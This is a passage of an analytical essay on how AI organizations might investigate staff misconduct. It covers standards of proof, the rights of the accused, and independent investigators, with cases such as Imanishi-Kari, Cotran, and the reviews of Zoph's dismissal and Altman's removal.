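The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the same record and an independent second accuser give a probability of 0.57. With a prior of 0.50, they give 0.92. Kaplow gives an example in which tribunals see 20 harmful acts for every 100 harmless ones, and harmful acts are twice as likely to produce a certain kind of evidence. Only two in seven cases with that evidence involve a harmful act, so a tribunal using the preponderance standard should clear the accused even though the evidence raises the probability of guilt.

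The reverse happens with 200 harmful acts and 25 harmless ones. Evidence four times as likely to come from a harmless act still leaves a two-thirds chance of guilt. Few people would accept a finding of guilt on that basis, since the only thing against the accused is what other people did. An investigator can limit the problem by writing down her likelihood ratios, trying several priors, and being wary of any finding that depends on a high prior. The ratios are judgments, so the arithmetic is better for exposing weak reasoning than for producing a verdict.

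### Hidden training on test questions

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 91 percent on a public benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 questions that developers use to compare models. Its previous model scored 72 percent. The technical report says the team removed the benchmark's questions from the training data. A data engineer alleges that the six-person team trained the model on the questions and answers and hid the fact.

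If this is true, the score is partly due to the model having memorized the answers, and the report's statement about the data is false. That would be falsification if the federal definitions are applied here. But the allegation combines several claims, and different records are relevant to each.

| Record | What it could show |
| --- | --- |
| List of training files, with a digital fingerprint of each | Whether the test questions were in the training data |
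| Settings of the training run | Whether the released model used that version of the data |
| Version history of the filtering code | Who switched off the filter that removes test questions, and when |
| The filter's log | How many matches it found, and who received the warning |
| Access records for the answer file | Who opened or copied it |
| Messages and drafts of the technical report | What each person knew when they described the data as clean |

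An investigator could also have somebody write 200 new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores only 74 percent on those, lower than on the original questions, it has probably seen the originals. This result might be ten times as likely if the test questions were in the training data as if they were not, which makes it strong evidence that they were. But it is almost no evidence of whether anybody knew, because it is about equally likely whether the team put the questions there deliberately or an automated search of the web picked up a copy.

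The filter's log and the messages are better evidence of what each person knew. Suppose the log shows that the filter found 940 matches and warned two people. One of them switched it off the next day and wrote to the other, "We can rerun it after launch." That is good evidence against the person who wrote the message and some evidence against the one who received it, but it is not evidence about the other four. The company needs a separate finding for each person, even though the engineer accused the team. If the second person never opened either message, he may have been careless, but the federal definition of recklessness requires indifference to a *known* risk.

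Departure from accepted practice may be the easiest part to prove. The team can hardly argue that removing test questions is optional if it claimed in its own report to have removed them.

If the list of training files is missing, the investigator has to find out why. If a lead erased it the evening he learned of the complaint, the erasure is evidence against him under section 93.105. If the company's storage deletes such lists automatically after 30 days, the gap is not evidence of misconduct under the current rule. Because the company has the burden of proof, it would then have to prove misconduct without the list its own system deleted.

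An allegation can fail the preponderance standard even when each of its parts passes. Suppose the committee is 80 percent sure that the test questions were in the training data, and 60 percent sure that, if so, the lead knew. Each claim passes 50 percent, but the chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that preponderance should be a comparison of probabilities instead of a fixed threshold of 0.5, which removes the paradox. In this example, the account in which the lead knew has a probability of 48 percent, so it meets Cheng's standard because it is more probable than either the account in which he did not know (32 percent) or the one in which the data was clean (20 percent).

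That may be a reasonable way to settle a lawsuit over money, but it is less attractive for deciding whether to call somebody a fraud, because the committee would be finding against the lead while believing he was probably not guilty. Section 93.103 requires proof of "the allegation," which suggests that the committee should ask whether the whole allegation is more likely true than not. Here it should keep looking for evidence about the lead, or clear him.

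### The campus dispute over stricter proof

American universities have argued for years about whether findings that can end someone's education or career need more than a preponderance of the evidence. The argument concerns sexual harassment and assault investigations under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in federally funded education programs.

The Department of Education's 2020 rule lets each school choose between preponderance and clear and convincing evidence, as SUNY's *Standard of Evidence* explains. The school has to state its choice and apply the same standard to complaints against students and employees. If a university has promised its professors the clear and convincing standard in a union contract, it must either renegotiate or use that standard for students too. The rule also requires schools to presume that the accused is not responsible, according to DFI (2025), an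 advocacy group.

A 2024 rule made preponderance the default and let schools use the stricter standard only if they did so in all comparable proceedings. Critics, including those in Stanford Law School's *New Title IX Regs Radically Revamp Campus Disciplinary Proceedings* (2024), called the default "50% plus a feather" and objected that the rule no longer required live hearings and cross-examination.

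A federal court struck down the entire 2024 Title IX rule in early 2025, and the Department of Education said it would return to enforcing the 2020 rule (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In September 2026 the department formally rescinded the 2024 rule and reinstated the 2020 rule (Walsh, *Ed. Dept. Officially Kills Biden Rule That Added LGBTQ+ Protections*, 2026). Schools can therefore choose their standard of proof again. More changes may follow, since Nixon Peabody's *Higher Ed Rules to Watch* (2026) lists Title IX on the department's agenda.

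Supporters of the stricter standard think a wrongful finding is worse than a wrongful clearance. FIRE, a civil liberties group, advocates the "clear and convincing evidence" standard because it requires "reasonable certainty", which reduces the risk of punishing an innocent person. Campus proceedings also lack some of the protections of a court, and supporters of stricter proof say a high standard partly makes up for this.

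Defenders of preponderance reply that a higher standard favors the accused over the accuser, even though neither deserves to be believed less than the other. If a university clears a man when the allegation against him is 70 percent likely to be true, his accuser may have to share a building with someone who probably assaulted her. Civil courts use preponderance for most lawsuits, including ones that can bankrupt a defendant. HHS also uses it for research misconduct, although a finding can end a scientist's career.

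An AI organization faces the same disagreement without a regulator to settle it. In a small field, a finding may follow someone to every future job, which raises *a*, the harm of a wrong finding. Someone wrongly cleared may also soon be supervising junior staff or running safety tests at another lab, which raises *b*, the harm of a wrong clearance. Neither effect is obviously larger. The quality of the procedure may matter more than either. A lab that lets the accused see and answer the evidence has a stronger case for using the preponderance standard than one that does not.

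### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow thinks arguments like this should start with how the standard of proof changes what people other than the accused do before there is any case. Both sides instead start with how likely it is that the accused did it.

In one model of the burden of proof, some people have opportunities to do harmful things and others to do harmless things that look similar. A lower threshold of proof makes punishment more likely for both groups. It deters some harmful acts, but it also leads people to give up some harmless, useful activities for fear of a mistaken finding. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent and how much harm or benefit those acts would cause. It could be far stricter or far laxer than preponderance of the evidence.

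This matters to AI organizations because enforcing some rules discourages much more useful work than enforcing others. Few honest activities look like secretly training on a benchmark's answers, so a low standard of proof for that charge would discourage little of value. But talking to an outside safety evaluator can look like leaking secrets. If a company punishes suspected leaks on weak evidence, its researchers may stop answering even the evaluator's questions that they are free to answer. Kaplow's reasoning would support requiring stronger proof of leaking, unless the danger from leaks outweighs the value of the lost conversations.

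Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can produce more mistaken findings. Suppose researchers across a large company falsify 10 results a year under a lax standard and 30 under a strict one, because they have less to fear. Each case draws four innocent colleagues into an investigation. Investigators wrongly find against 4 percent of these colleagues under the lax standard and 2 percent under the strict one. The strict standard produces 2.4 mistaken findings a year, compared with 1.6 under the lax one, because three times as many innocent people are investigated. These figures are invented, and Kaplow claims only that such a result is plausible.

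The theory is hard to apply because, as Kaplow acknowledges, sensible recommendations would need evidence about each setting that is not readily available. A nonprofit that handles one serious case every three years will never learn how its standard of proof affects deterrence.

Lowering the standard of proof to deter misconduct is also objectionable in principle. An accused person can fairly say that the organization should judge him on what he did, and should not find against him on weak evidence as a warning to others. An official who may lower the standard for deterrence can also lower it to find against someone she dislikes. Kaplow mentions that strong proof requirements can stop governments from pursuing their political opponents, and a chief executive with an outspoken critic on the staff has a similar temptation. His argument is therefore most useful when an organization is writing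 its policy and does not yet know who will be accused. Once a case begins, the official should apply the standard already in force.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

A real case involves several decisions with different consequences, though most of the debate assumes only one. A lab may have to decide whether to restrict someone's access while it investigates, then whether to make a finding, and then whether to dismiss them. The weights below are examples.

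| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly (*a*) to cost of wrongly not acting (*b*) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend access to the test records for two weeks | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| Make a finding and keep it confidential | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Dismiss him | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

There is a strong case for requiring little evidence to restrict someone's access to files at the start of an investigation. Losing access for two weeks inconveniences an innocent person, but a guilty person who kept it could destroy evidence. Kaplow compares decisions about future conduct to medical treatment, in which a doctor weighs the benefit to a sick patient against the harm to a healthy one. No doctor would require the same 50 percent probability of illness for a blood test as for open-heart surgery. The lab can restrict access without believing that the accused did anything wrong, and it should tell the accused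 this.

Interim measures do more harm the longer they last. After six months of suspension, an AI researcher may have missed a generation of models, and colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions about the allegation. A measure that was reasonable in the first two weeks with a 20 percent chance that the allegation was true may need much better evidence by the third month. The lab should set an end date for each interim step and require a fresh decision to extend it. It should also choose the narrowest step that works, such as making the researcher's access to the records read-only instead of sending him home.

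Setting a higher threshold for dismissal than for a finding is harder to defend. When the probability falls between the two thresholds, the lab announces that a man probably harassed a colleague and then keeps him on. In the dinner-invitation case, a probability of 0.63 or 0.67 would fall in that range. The accuser may reasonably ask why the lab believes her enough to record a finding but not enough to act on it. Most of the harm to the accused may come from the finding itself, because people in a small field learn of it whether or not he keeps his job.

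Requiring less proof for a finding of misconduct than for dismissal can work if the lab can keep the finding confidential and has useful measures short of dismissal. It could move a manager out of supervisory roles, or have another team check a researcher's results for a year. These measures protect other people while doing less harm to someone who may be innocent. If a finding is bound to become public, it will do most of the harm that dismissal would, and the stricter standard should probably apply to the finding too.

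A simpler policy would use one standard of proof for deciding what happened, then base the penalty on how serious the misconduct was. This is easier to explain, and it prevents a manager from choosing the standard that gives the result she wants. Its drawback is that the same misconduct leads to the same dismissal whether the evidence makes it 51 percent or 99 percent likely.

Any policy has to apply the same thresholds to a junior analyst and a founder, and it has to prevent the organization from bypassing them. An at-will employer that cannot prove an allegation to its own standard can usually still fire the person for "loss of confidence." If the policy allows this, the standard of proof protects only the person's record, and it may not protect even that, since colleagues will guess the reason for the firing.

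## What the accused is entitled to

A standard of proof protects an innocent person only if somebody tests the evidence, and the accused is often best placed to do it. He knows which script he ran, who else used his account and why a file has the wrong date. Most of his rights exist to get that knowledge to the investigators before anyone decides the case.

### Rights under the federal rule

The federal research-misconduct rule contains a detailed version of these rights, and any lab could copy it.

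The accused needs written notice of each allegation so that he knows what to answer. If a manager mentions only "concerns about the March evaluation," a team lead may spend his interview defending the scoring software, when the complaint is that he left eleven runs out of his report. Under HHS's rule, an institution must try in good faith to notify the accused in writing by the time an inquiry begins, and must notify him again before an investigation. If investigators add an allegation later, they must give him written notice of that too, so that if they fail to prove falsification, they can't find him guilty of something else he had no chance to answer.

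Access to the evidence helps the accused catch misread records. Suppose a team lead at a California lab deletes test files at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday in January, and the lab receives a complaint at 8 p.m. The server log uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead, so the deletion appears as 1 a.m. on Wednesday. An investigator who took that for local time could suspect a cover-up. The team lead would probably spot the mistake at once if he saw the log. The rule gives him copies of the secured records, or supervised access to them, "where appropriate." Once he receives the draft report, he must get access to everything the committee considered or relied on.

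The accused also needs a chance to answer and to name witnesses, because an investigator who hears only from the accuser will tend to follow the accuser's leads. The rule requires investigators to interview any available witness he names who has relevant information. He is not allowed to attend witnesses' interviews, but he must receive the transcripts, because an investigator taking notes can write "he knew" when the witness said "he might have known." Each witness can correct their own transcript, and investigators number every exhibit they show so that a reader can tell which file a witness was talking about.

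The accused has 30 days to respond to a draft report, which lets them address the committee's reasoning as well as its evidence. The committee could still dismiss their comments, but the final report must include those comments and the committee's consideration of them.

Written reasons prevent a decision from resting on something the accused was never told about. For each allegation it upholds, the committee must state the type of misconduct and whether the accused acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must also summarize the facts and analysis and consider his explanation. If the accuser named several people, each gets a separate report, which makes it harder for evidence against one to count against the others. A recommendation to clear the accused also needs a detailed rationale, which gives the accuser some protection against a whitewash.

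The federal rule leaves appeals optional, but an appeal can catch mistakes that investigators cannot see in their own work. To be useful, it should go to someone who took no part in the finding and can consider new evidence.

Even a correct finding can lead to the wrong penalty. When HHS chooses its own sanctions, it considers factors including whether the person acted knowingly or recklessly, whether the misconduct was isolated or part of a pattern, and its impact. Someone who recklessly reported one wrong figure should not get the same penalty as someone who invented a year of results. If the institution makes no finding of misconduct, the accused can ask it to make reasonable efforts to restore his reputation. A lab could do this by writing to everyone it had told about the allegation.

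### The Imanishi-Kari case

A dispute that ran from 1986 to 1996 shows what can happen without these rights. In April 1986 the MIT immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others published a paper in *Cell* on antibody genes in mice. The next month Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 notebook pages that seemed inconsistent with the published data. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT looked into her concerns and found no misconduct. In January 1989 an NIH panel called for corrections to the paper but also found no fraud.

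NIH reopened the case that year, under pressure from Congressman John Dingell. Its new Office of Scientific Integrity had no published procedures. Kevles, a historian who had publicly defended Imanishi-Kari, describes what followed in *Scientific Fraud and Misconduct in American Political Culture*. In August the head of the office promised her access to the allegations and all the related evidence, but by late October the office had changed its plans. It gave her no list of specific charges and did not let her see the evidence, learn what witnesses had said or cross-examine them.

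In 1991 somebody leaked the office's confidential draft report, which concluded that she had committed fraud. Baltimore lost the presidency of Rockefeller University that year because he had defended her. Mervis reported in *NIH Cuts Research Funding Of Scientist Under Investigation For Cell Paper Data* that NIH had begun to withdraw her funding while the investigation was still open. ORI, the successor office, issued the final report in 1994. It contained 19 counts of misconduct, according to Taubes in *Busting the Busters*, and officials proposed to bar her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

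Thereza Imanishi-Kari appealed to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board. *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) records a 28-day hearing before two board members and an outside scientist, with more than 70 laboratory notebooks in evidence. The hearing was her first opportunity to question the witnesses against her and test the experts' opinions.

Much of ORI's case depended on the US Secret Service, whose document examiners had tested the ink, paper and printer tapes in one of her notebooks. They assumed she had written the notebook in order, as the experiments happened. But she had gathered loose data over many months and put them into a binder much later, so out-of-sequence pages were to be expected in an honest notebook of this kind. The examiners seem to have taken their assumption from a 1989 letter in which her former lawyer agreed that the notebooks were "contemporaneous"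 but then explained that all the handwritten entries came after the experiments. If she had seen the analysis before anyone made findings, she could have pointed out the mistake years earlier.

Other parts of the case also weakened. One of ORI's two statisticians testified that he would not conclude from the statistics alone that she had made up data. Some of the notebooks that the examiners used for comparison came from a researcher whose hostility to her the panel called "longstanding and well-known." During and after the hearing, ORI tried to widen the charges to include bad practice and bad judgment. The panel refused because nobody had made those charges earlier, so she could not have answered them.

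In June 1996 the panel decided that the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had not proved any charge by a preponderance of the evidence. In its *ORI Newsletter*, the office attributed the result largely to the panel's rejection of the Secret Service testimony. Tufts then made Imanishi-Kari an associate professor, according to Goodman's *Multiple Investigations*.

The panel called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts" and could not rule out that she had changed parts of the notebook in 1988. In a radio discussion transcribed in NASW's *Scientific Misconduct Is 'Talk of the Nation' on NPR's 'Science Friday'* (1998), Philip Hilts, who covered the case for the New York Times, disputed that she had been "found innocent." The appeal also gave her new judges and her own expert witnesses, so access to the evidence cannot fully explain the outcome. But it is hard to see how the mistake about the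 notebook could have survived an early reading by the person who had put the notebook together.

The current federal rule would have given her written charges, transcripts and the evidence behind the draft report, but not the hearing that cleared her. An older federal guide, *Appeals to DAB*, lists the rights to have a lawyer, request documents and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing stage. Today a judge reviews the written record instead. HHS had proposed limited hearings for genuine disputes of fact, but dropped them after a commenter argued that the earlier stages made them unnecessary. Dropping them is reasonable if the institution has given the accused full access. Otherwise, the accused has no later chance to expose an expert's false assumption by questioning the expert.

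### What courts ask of employers

Courts in California and Britain require less of a private employer than HHS requires of a university. In the California Supreme Court case *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc.* (1998), an insurance brokerage had fired a senior vice president after two employees accused him of sexual harassment. Before firing him, the company read him their statements, suspended him and interviewed 21 people, five of them at his request. At trial he denied the harassment, testified that he had had consensual affairs with both women, and produced hotel receipts to support his account of one affair. Both women denied the affairs. The jury found that he had not done what the company fired him for, and valued his lost pay at $1.78 million.

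The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the jury had decided whether the misconduct happened. Where an employer has agreed to dismiss only for good cause, the jury should instead decide whether the employer acted honestly and had reasonable grounds. The court's definition of good cause, as reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, requires a reasoned conclusion based on substantial evidence from an adequate investigation that includes notice to the employee and a chance to respond.

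Michigan's highest court had taken the opposite view in 1980, reasoning that a promise to fire only for cause would be "illusory" if the employer were the sole judge of the facts. California's judges thought that reviewing the employer's reasonableness would give the promise enough force without having a jury redo every investigation. Under California's rule, an employer can therefore lawfully fire an innocent person. Proskauer's *Jameson v. Pacific Gas & Elec. Co* (2018), a law firm's summary of a later appeal, describes an investigator who spent about 50 hours on a case, interviewed ten people and concluded that an employee had retaliated against a colleague over a safety complaint. The court upheld his dismissal and said that the issue was not whether her conclusions were correct. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, points out that an employer that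 turns out to be wrong still has to show that it investigated appropriately.

The *Cotran* facts also show why the form of notice matters. The vice president testified that he did not mention the affairs at his first meeting because he was frightened and felt "ambushed." If the company had sent him the statements a few days ahead, it might have heard his account and seen the receipts before it decided.

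British tribunals apply a similar test from *British Home Stores v Burchell*, a 1978 case about suspected dishonesty over staff purchases. The employer must have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for the belief, and investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances. As in California, the tribunal does not retry the allegation.

Acas, a public body that helps resolve workplace disputes in Britain, publishes a code of practice with more detailed steps. The employer should describe the alleged misconduct and its possible consequences in writing, and normally include copies of the written evidence. It should hold a meeting where the employee can answer the allegations with a colleague or union representative present, and it should offer an appeal. Where practicable, one person should investigate and another should decide. A tribunal can raise an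 employee's compensation by up to 25 percent if the employer unreasonably ignored the code. Employees generally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, though this is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

An engineer in Google DeepMind's London office who has worked there long enough can therefore challenge a careless investigation, but most American engineers cannot. *Cotran* applies only if the employer has promised, expressly or implicitly, to dismiss only for good cause. In *Jameson v. Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (California Court of Appeal, 2017), PG&E argued that its employee worked at will and so had no such promise. An at-will employee usually has no legal claim over a poor investigation, because the employer did not have to investigate at all. A lab can change this by putting the promise in its contracts, though its lawyers may warn that staff could then sue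 to enforce it.

### The dismissal of Barret Zoph

On January 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Barret Zoph, a cofounder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, and two of his colleagues. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, cite a report by the publication Core Memory that Murati, the startup's chief executive, told staff the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct." Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo wrote of the reported ethical concerns, "We do not share these concerns." Zoph and the two companies gave Fortune no on-the-record comment.

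If Simo's dates are right, Murati fired Zoph two days after learning that he might leave. The timing fits either a dismissal for misconduct or one prompted by his plans. His new job is weak evidence in his favor, because Simo said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want him. Thinking Machines was not a neutral source either, because it was losing several researchers to a competitor.

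Outsiders could not tell what Zoph had allegedly done, because "unethical conduct" does not identify an act. They also could not tell whether anyone had given him the allegation in writing, whether he had answered it, or who had made the decision. Simo's memo left it unclear whether OpenAI had examined the allegation and rejected it, considered it minor, or never learned the details. The public accounts of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October have the same gaps.

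Thinking Machines could have filled some of these gaps without revealing anything private. It could have said, if true, that an outside lawyer had investigated, that Zoph had seen the allegations and replied, and that a director other than Murati had made the decision. If nobody had investigated, it would have been fairer to announce his departure without giving a reason. The company may not have meant the phrase to become public, but a chief executive who uses such words in front of a whole staff should expect that to happen. The accusation is too vague for Zoph to rebut and, if it is accurate, too vague to tell his new colleagues what to watch for.

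### Questioning the accuser

The Imanishi-Kari hearing is a good argument for cross-examination, but its most important witnesses were professional document examiners. By contrast, an accuser who works near the accused may keep quiet if she expects him or his lawyer to question her.

*Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), a California Supreme Court case, concerned a student whom the University of Southern California had expelled for violence against his former girlfriend. He said they had been playing. She told the investigator she was "freaked out" that he would learn of her statement, but later withdrew the statement, said he had never abused her, and accused university staff of manipulating her. The university also had two eyewitnesses and a grainy video.

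The court held that a private university must give an accused student notice of the charges and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but does not have to let the student cross-examine witnesses at a live hearing, even through an intermediary. It left private organizations to devise their own methods. The university had let each student read the evidence and submit questions, which an official would ask the other student at a separate hearing. Both students read the evidence and replied in writing, but neither submitted questions or attended a hearing.

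The accuser's change of account could support either side of the argument. A witness may take back a true statement because she is afraid, or a false one that investigators pushed her into making. Fear of the accused is a reason to keep him out of the room, but somebody still needs to ask her about the change.

For most labs, written questions through the investigator are a sensible compromise. The accused reads the accuser's transcript and sends his questions within, say, five working days. The investigator asks them, rewording any that are hostile, and records a reason for each one she leaves out. The accused then reads the answers and can send a second round of questions. This gives a dishonest witness more time to prepare, and only the investigator can follow up an evasive reply on the spot. These drawbacks matter most when a case depends on two people's memories of a private conversation.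 In such a case, if the accuser is willing, the investigator could question the accuser by video while the accused listens elsewhere and sends follow-up questions by message.

Expert witnesses need less protection than other witnesses. An engineer who analyzed server logs for the investigator has little to fear from the accused, and direct questions might expose an error in the analysis, such as a mistake about time zones.

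### Cutting off access before a hearing

Sometimes a lab must act before hearing from the accused. If it suspects that an engineer is copying an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), a week's written notice would give her time to finish. The lab should cut off her access first and tell her why the same day.

Within a few days of a suspension, an official who did not order it should read the accused's written answer and decide whether the risk that prompted the suspension still exists. Under the Acas code, employers should likewise keep a paid suspension as brief as possible, review it, and make clear that it is not a disciplinary action.

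Suspension can also make it hard for the accused to prepare her defense, since her messages, notes and code are on systems she can no longer open. The lab could let her search them under supervision, much as the federal rule provides for research records, or ask someone outside the investigation to retrieve the files she wants. If the case involves model weights, she will need the access logs and any messages in which somebody told her to move the files, but rarely the weights themselves.

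A lab should keep paying an accused employee and let their shares vest until it makes a finding. Otherwise, the loss of money can turn a precaution into a penalty, as it did when NIH began withdrawing Imanishi-Kari's funding before it had proved anything. For an engineer with $2 million in shares vesting evenly over four years, a suspension that stops vesting costs about $42,000 a month.

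## Independent investigators and published findings

An accused researcher can read the evidence, respond to it and name witnesses, and still lose because the person judging the answers needs a particular result. An accuser runs the same risk, especially if the accused runs the company. Both have reason to ask who the investigator works for and whether anyone else will see the findings.

### Honest investigators without independence

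Impartiality is a willingness to follow the evidence to either result. A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway an investigator, whether or not it does. Under Idaho State University's *Research Integrity Officer (RIO) Responsibilities*, the officer checks everyone who handles a research-misconduct case for personal, professional and financial conflicts, and excludes anyone with an unresolved conflict. An old friendship with the accused would be a personal conflict, a joint paper would be a professional one, and shares in the accused person's company would be a financial one.

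An investigator is structurally independent if the organization sets up the investigation so that nobody with a stake in the result can control her work or what happens to it afterward.

Even when an investigator is impartial and has no conflict of interest, the person who appoints her can control what the lab learns. Suppose a lab hires a retired judge to investigate a team lead who ran a safety test twelve times and reported only the lowest score. The judge has never met anyone at the lab, owns no shares in it, and would write down whatever she found. But the head of research, who wants to launch the model, chose her, gave her ten days, and will be the only person to read her report. He asked her only whether the scoring software had a bug. She may correctly conclude that it did, but nobody asked her whether the bug explains all eleven missing scores.

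### Who controls the investigation

The most visible way to control an investigation is to choose who conducts it. A head of research who expects unfavorable findings can hire a firm that has never embarrassed a client. To prevent this, the lab could leave the choice to directors who had no part in the events, or list five investigators and let the accuser and the accused each strike one.

The scope of an investigation matters at least as much as the investigator's independence. An investigator asked "Did the scoring software have a bug?" could reach a very different conclusion from the same evidence than one asked "Why did the report leave out eleven results?" The lab should put the questions in writing before work begins and let the investigator add any that the evidence raises.

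A lab that pays for an investigation can also end it by cutting off the money. If the investigator bills by the month and the lab ends her contract in week five, her suspicions go unreported. The lab will usually have to pay anyway, since nobody else has a reason to, but it can fix a budget at the start and require a board vote to end the work early.

An executive who sees the draft report before anyone else can press for softer wording or withhold the report. This is harder if the investigator sends it to several directors at the same time, or if company policy already names the recipients.

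Someone must then decide what the report means for the accused. Under the federal research-misconduct rule, this deciding official cannot also be the research integrity officer, who runs the process (Code of Federal Regulations, *Institutional Deciding Official*, section 93.218, 2024). COGR, an association of research institutions, says the deciding official's role is limited to making the final determination.

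The roles are separated because people grow attached to their own work. An officer who has spent five months assembling a case against a researcher will find it hard to read the file as a stranger would. A separate official can notice that nobody interviewed the co-signer and send the file back.

Section 93.218 requires the deciding official and the integrity officer to be different people, but the deciding official may still be the integrity officer's boss. An officer who knows what outcome her boss wants may produce it. Some institutions go further. Albizu University's *Research Misconduct Manual 2021* (2021) also provides that the deciding official should have had no direct part in the assessment, inquiry or investigation.

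Separating the investigator from the decision-maker has a drawback, because the decision-maker has not met the witnesses and depends on someone else's account of them. American constitutional law does not require this separation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state medical board could investigate a doctor and then rule on his case without necessarily denying him due process. But courts can review a government agency's decisions, while a private lab that combines the two roles often has nobody above it, so the case for separating them is stronger there.

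### What an outside law firm adds

Good investigative lawyers know how to preserve records, question reluctant witnesses and check their answers against thousands of messages. They don't report to the accused executive, and their careers don't depend on whether he likes their conclusions. Staff may tell them things they wouldn't tell the human resources department.

An outside firm hired to investigate owes its loyalty to its client, the organization, and not to the accuser, the accused or the public. It may also hope that the organization will hire it again. If a board committee hires the firm, the committee directs the work, which helps only if the committee is independent of the people under investigation.

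Attorney–client privilege also protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers in an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, so careful lawyers begin an interview by warning the employee that they do not represent him and that the company may disclose what he says without asking him.

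Legal privilege lets a company investigate candidly. Without it, a board that asked lawyers to find the worst misconduct might produce evidence for the other side in a future lawsuit. Privilege also lets a company keep an unwelcome report secret, but it doesn't hide the underlying facts, since a court can still order the company to hand over the emails and test logs from the time of the events.

A company that reveals part of its lawyers' advice, or relies on it in court, may lose the privilege over the rest. This is a problem for an employer that wants to defend a dismissal by pointing to its careful investigation, as *Cotran* allows in California. A California appeal court indicated in *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997) that an employer cannot keep its investigation secret if it makes the adequacy of that investigation part of its defense.

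OpenAI has faced a similar problem in a copyright case about its training data. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), OpenAI first said that it had deleted datasets of pirated books because it was not using them. When the plaintiffs asked for details, the company said the reason was privileged. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had waived privilege by disclosing the reason. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein said OpenAI's messages involving its lawyers might still be privileged, but that the company's changes of position were "not a good look." The case did not involve a misconduct report, but any company lawyer who follows it will see a risk of losing privilege by explaining too much.

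### WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking for both men back (Fortune, 2024), and on November 21 the company decided to rehire them.

A new board then formed a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review. They interviewed several leading law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in firing Altman, but they had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back, so a harsh report would have called that agreement into question. The third member of the new board, Adam D'Angelo, had also sat on the old one.

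WilmerHale's mandate was to review the events surrounding the removal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. It examined management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others that it identified. It briefed the committee several times during the review. On the face of it, the lawyers had broad access and were free to pursue what they found.

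WilmerHale found that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust. According to the firm, the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The board had acted quickly, "without a full inquiry or an opportunity for Mr. Altman to address" its concerns. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman, and he rejoined the board.

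The summary contains no finding on the central question of whether Altman lacked candor, as the old board had alleged. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement accurately recounted its reasons, which means the directors believed the allegation and acted on it. The list of subjects that did not prompt the firing includes statements to investors, customers and partners, but not statements to the board.

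The phrase "did not mandate removal" is also a weak form of clearance, because conduct can justify firing a chief executive without requiring it. WilmerHale concluded that the board could fire Altman but did not have to, which is equally consistent with Altman having misled his directors and with the directors having misjudged him.

Some news reports overstated the summary's findings. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported in its text that the review had cleared Altman of wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing, but its headline omitted that qualification. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* went further and reported that the investigation had "exonerated" him and found the dismissal unjustified, though neither conclusion appears in WilmerHale's published findings.

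OpenAI never published a full report. In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker article, reported that the investigation produced no written report. If so, the directors relied on oral briefings, and a later board that wanted to check the reasoning would have to start from the lawyers' notes and the directors' memories.

Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, criticized Altman's leadership in the Economist in May 2024. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Readers could not compare these accounts with the evidence WilmerHale had collected.

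Some of the evidence came out instead through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). MLex (2025) also reported that in October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed that former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had to hand over a memo about Brockman that the board had reviewed before the firing.

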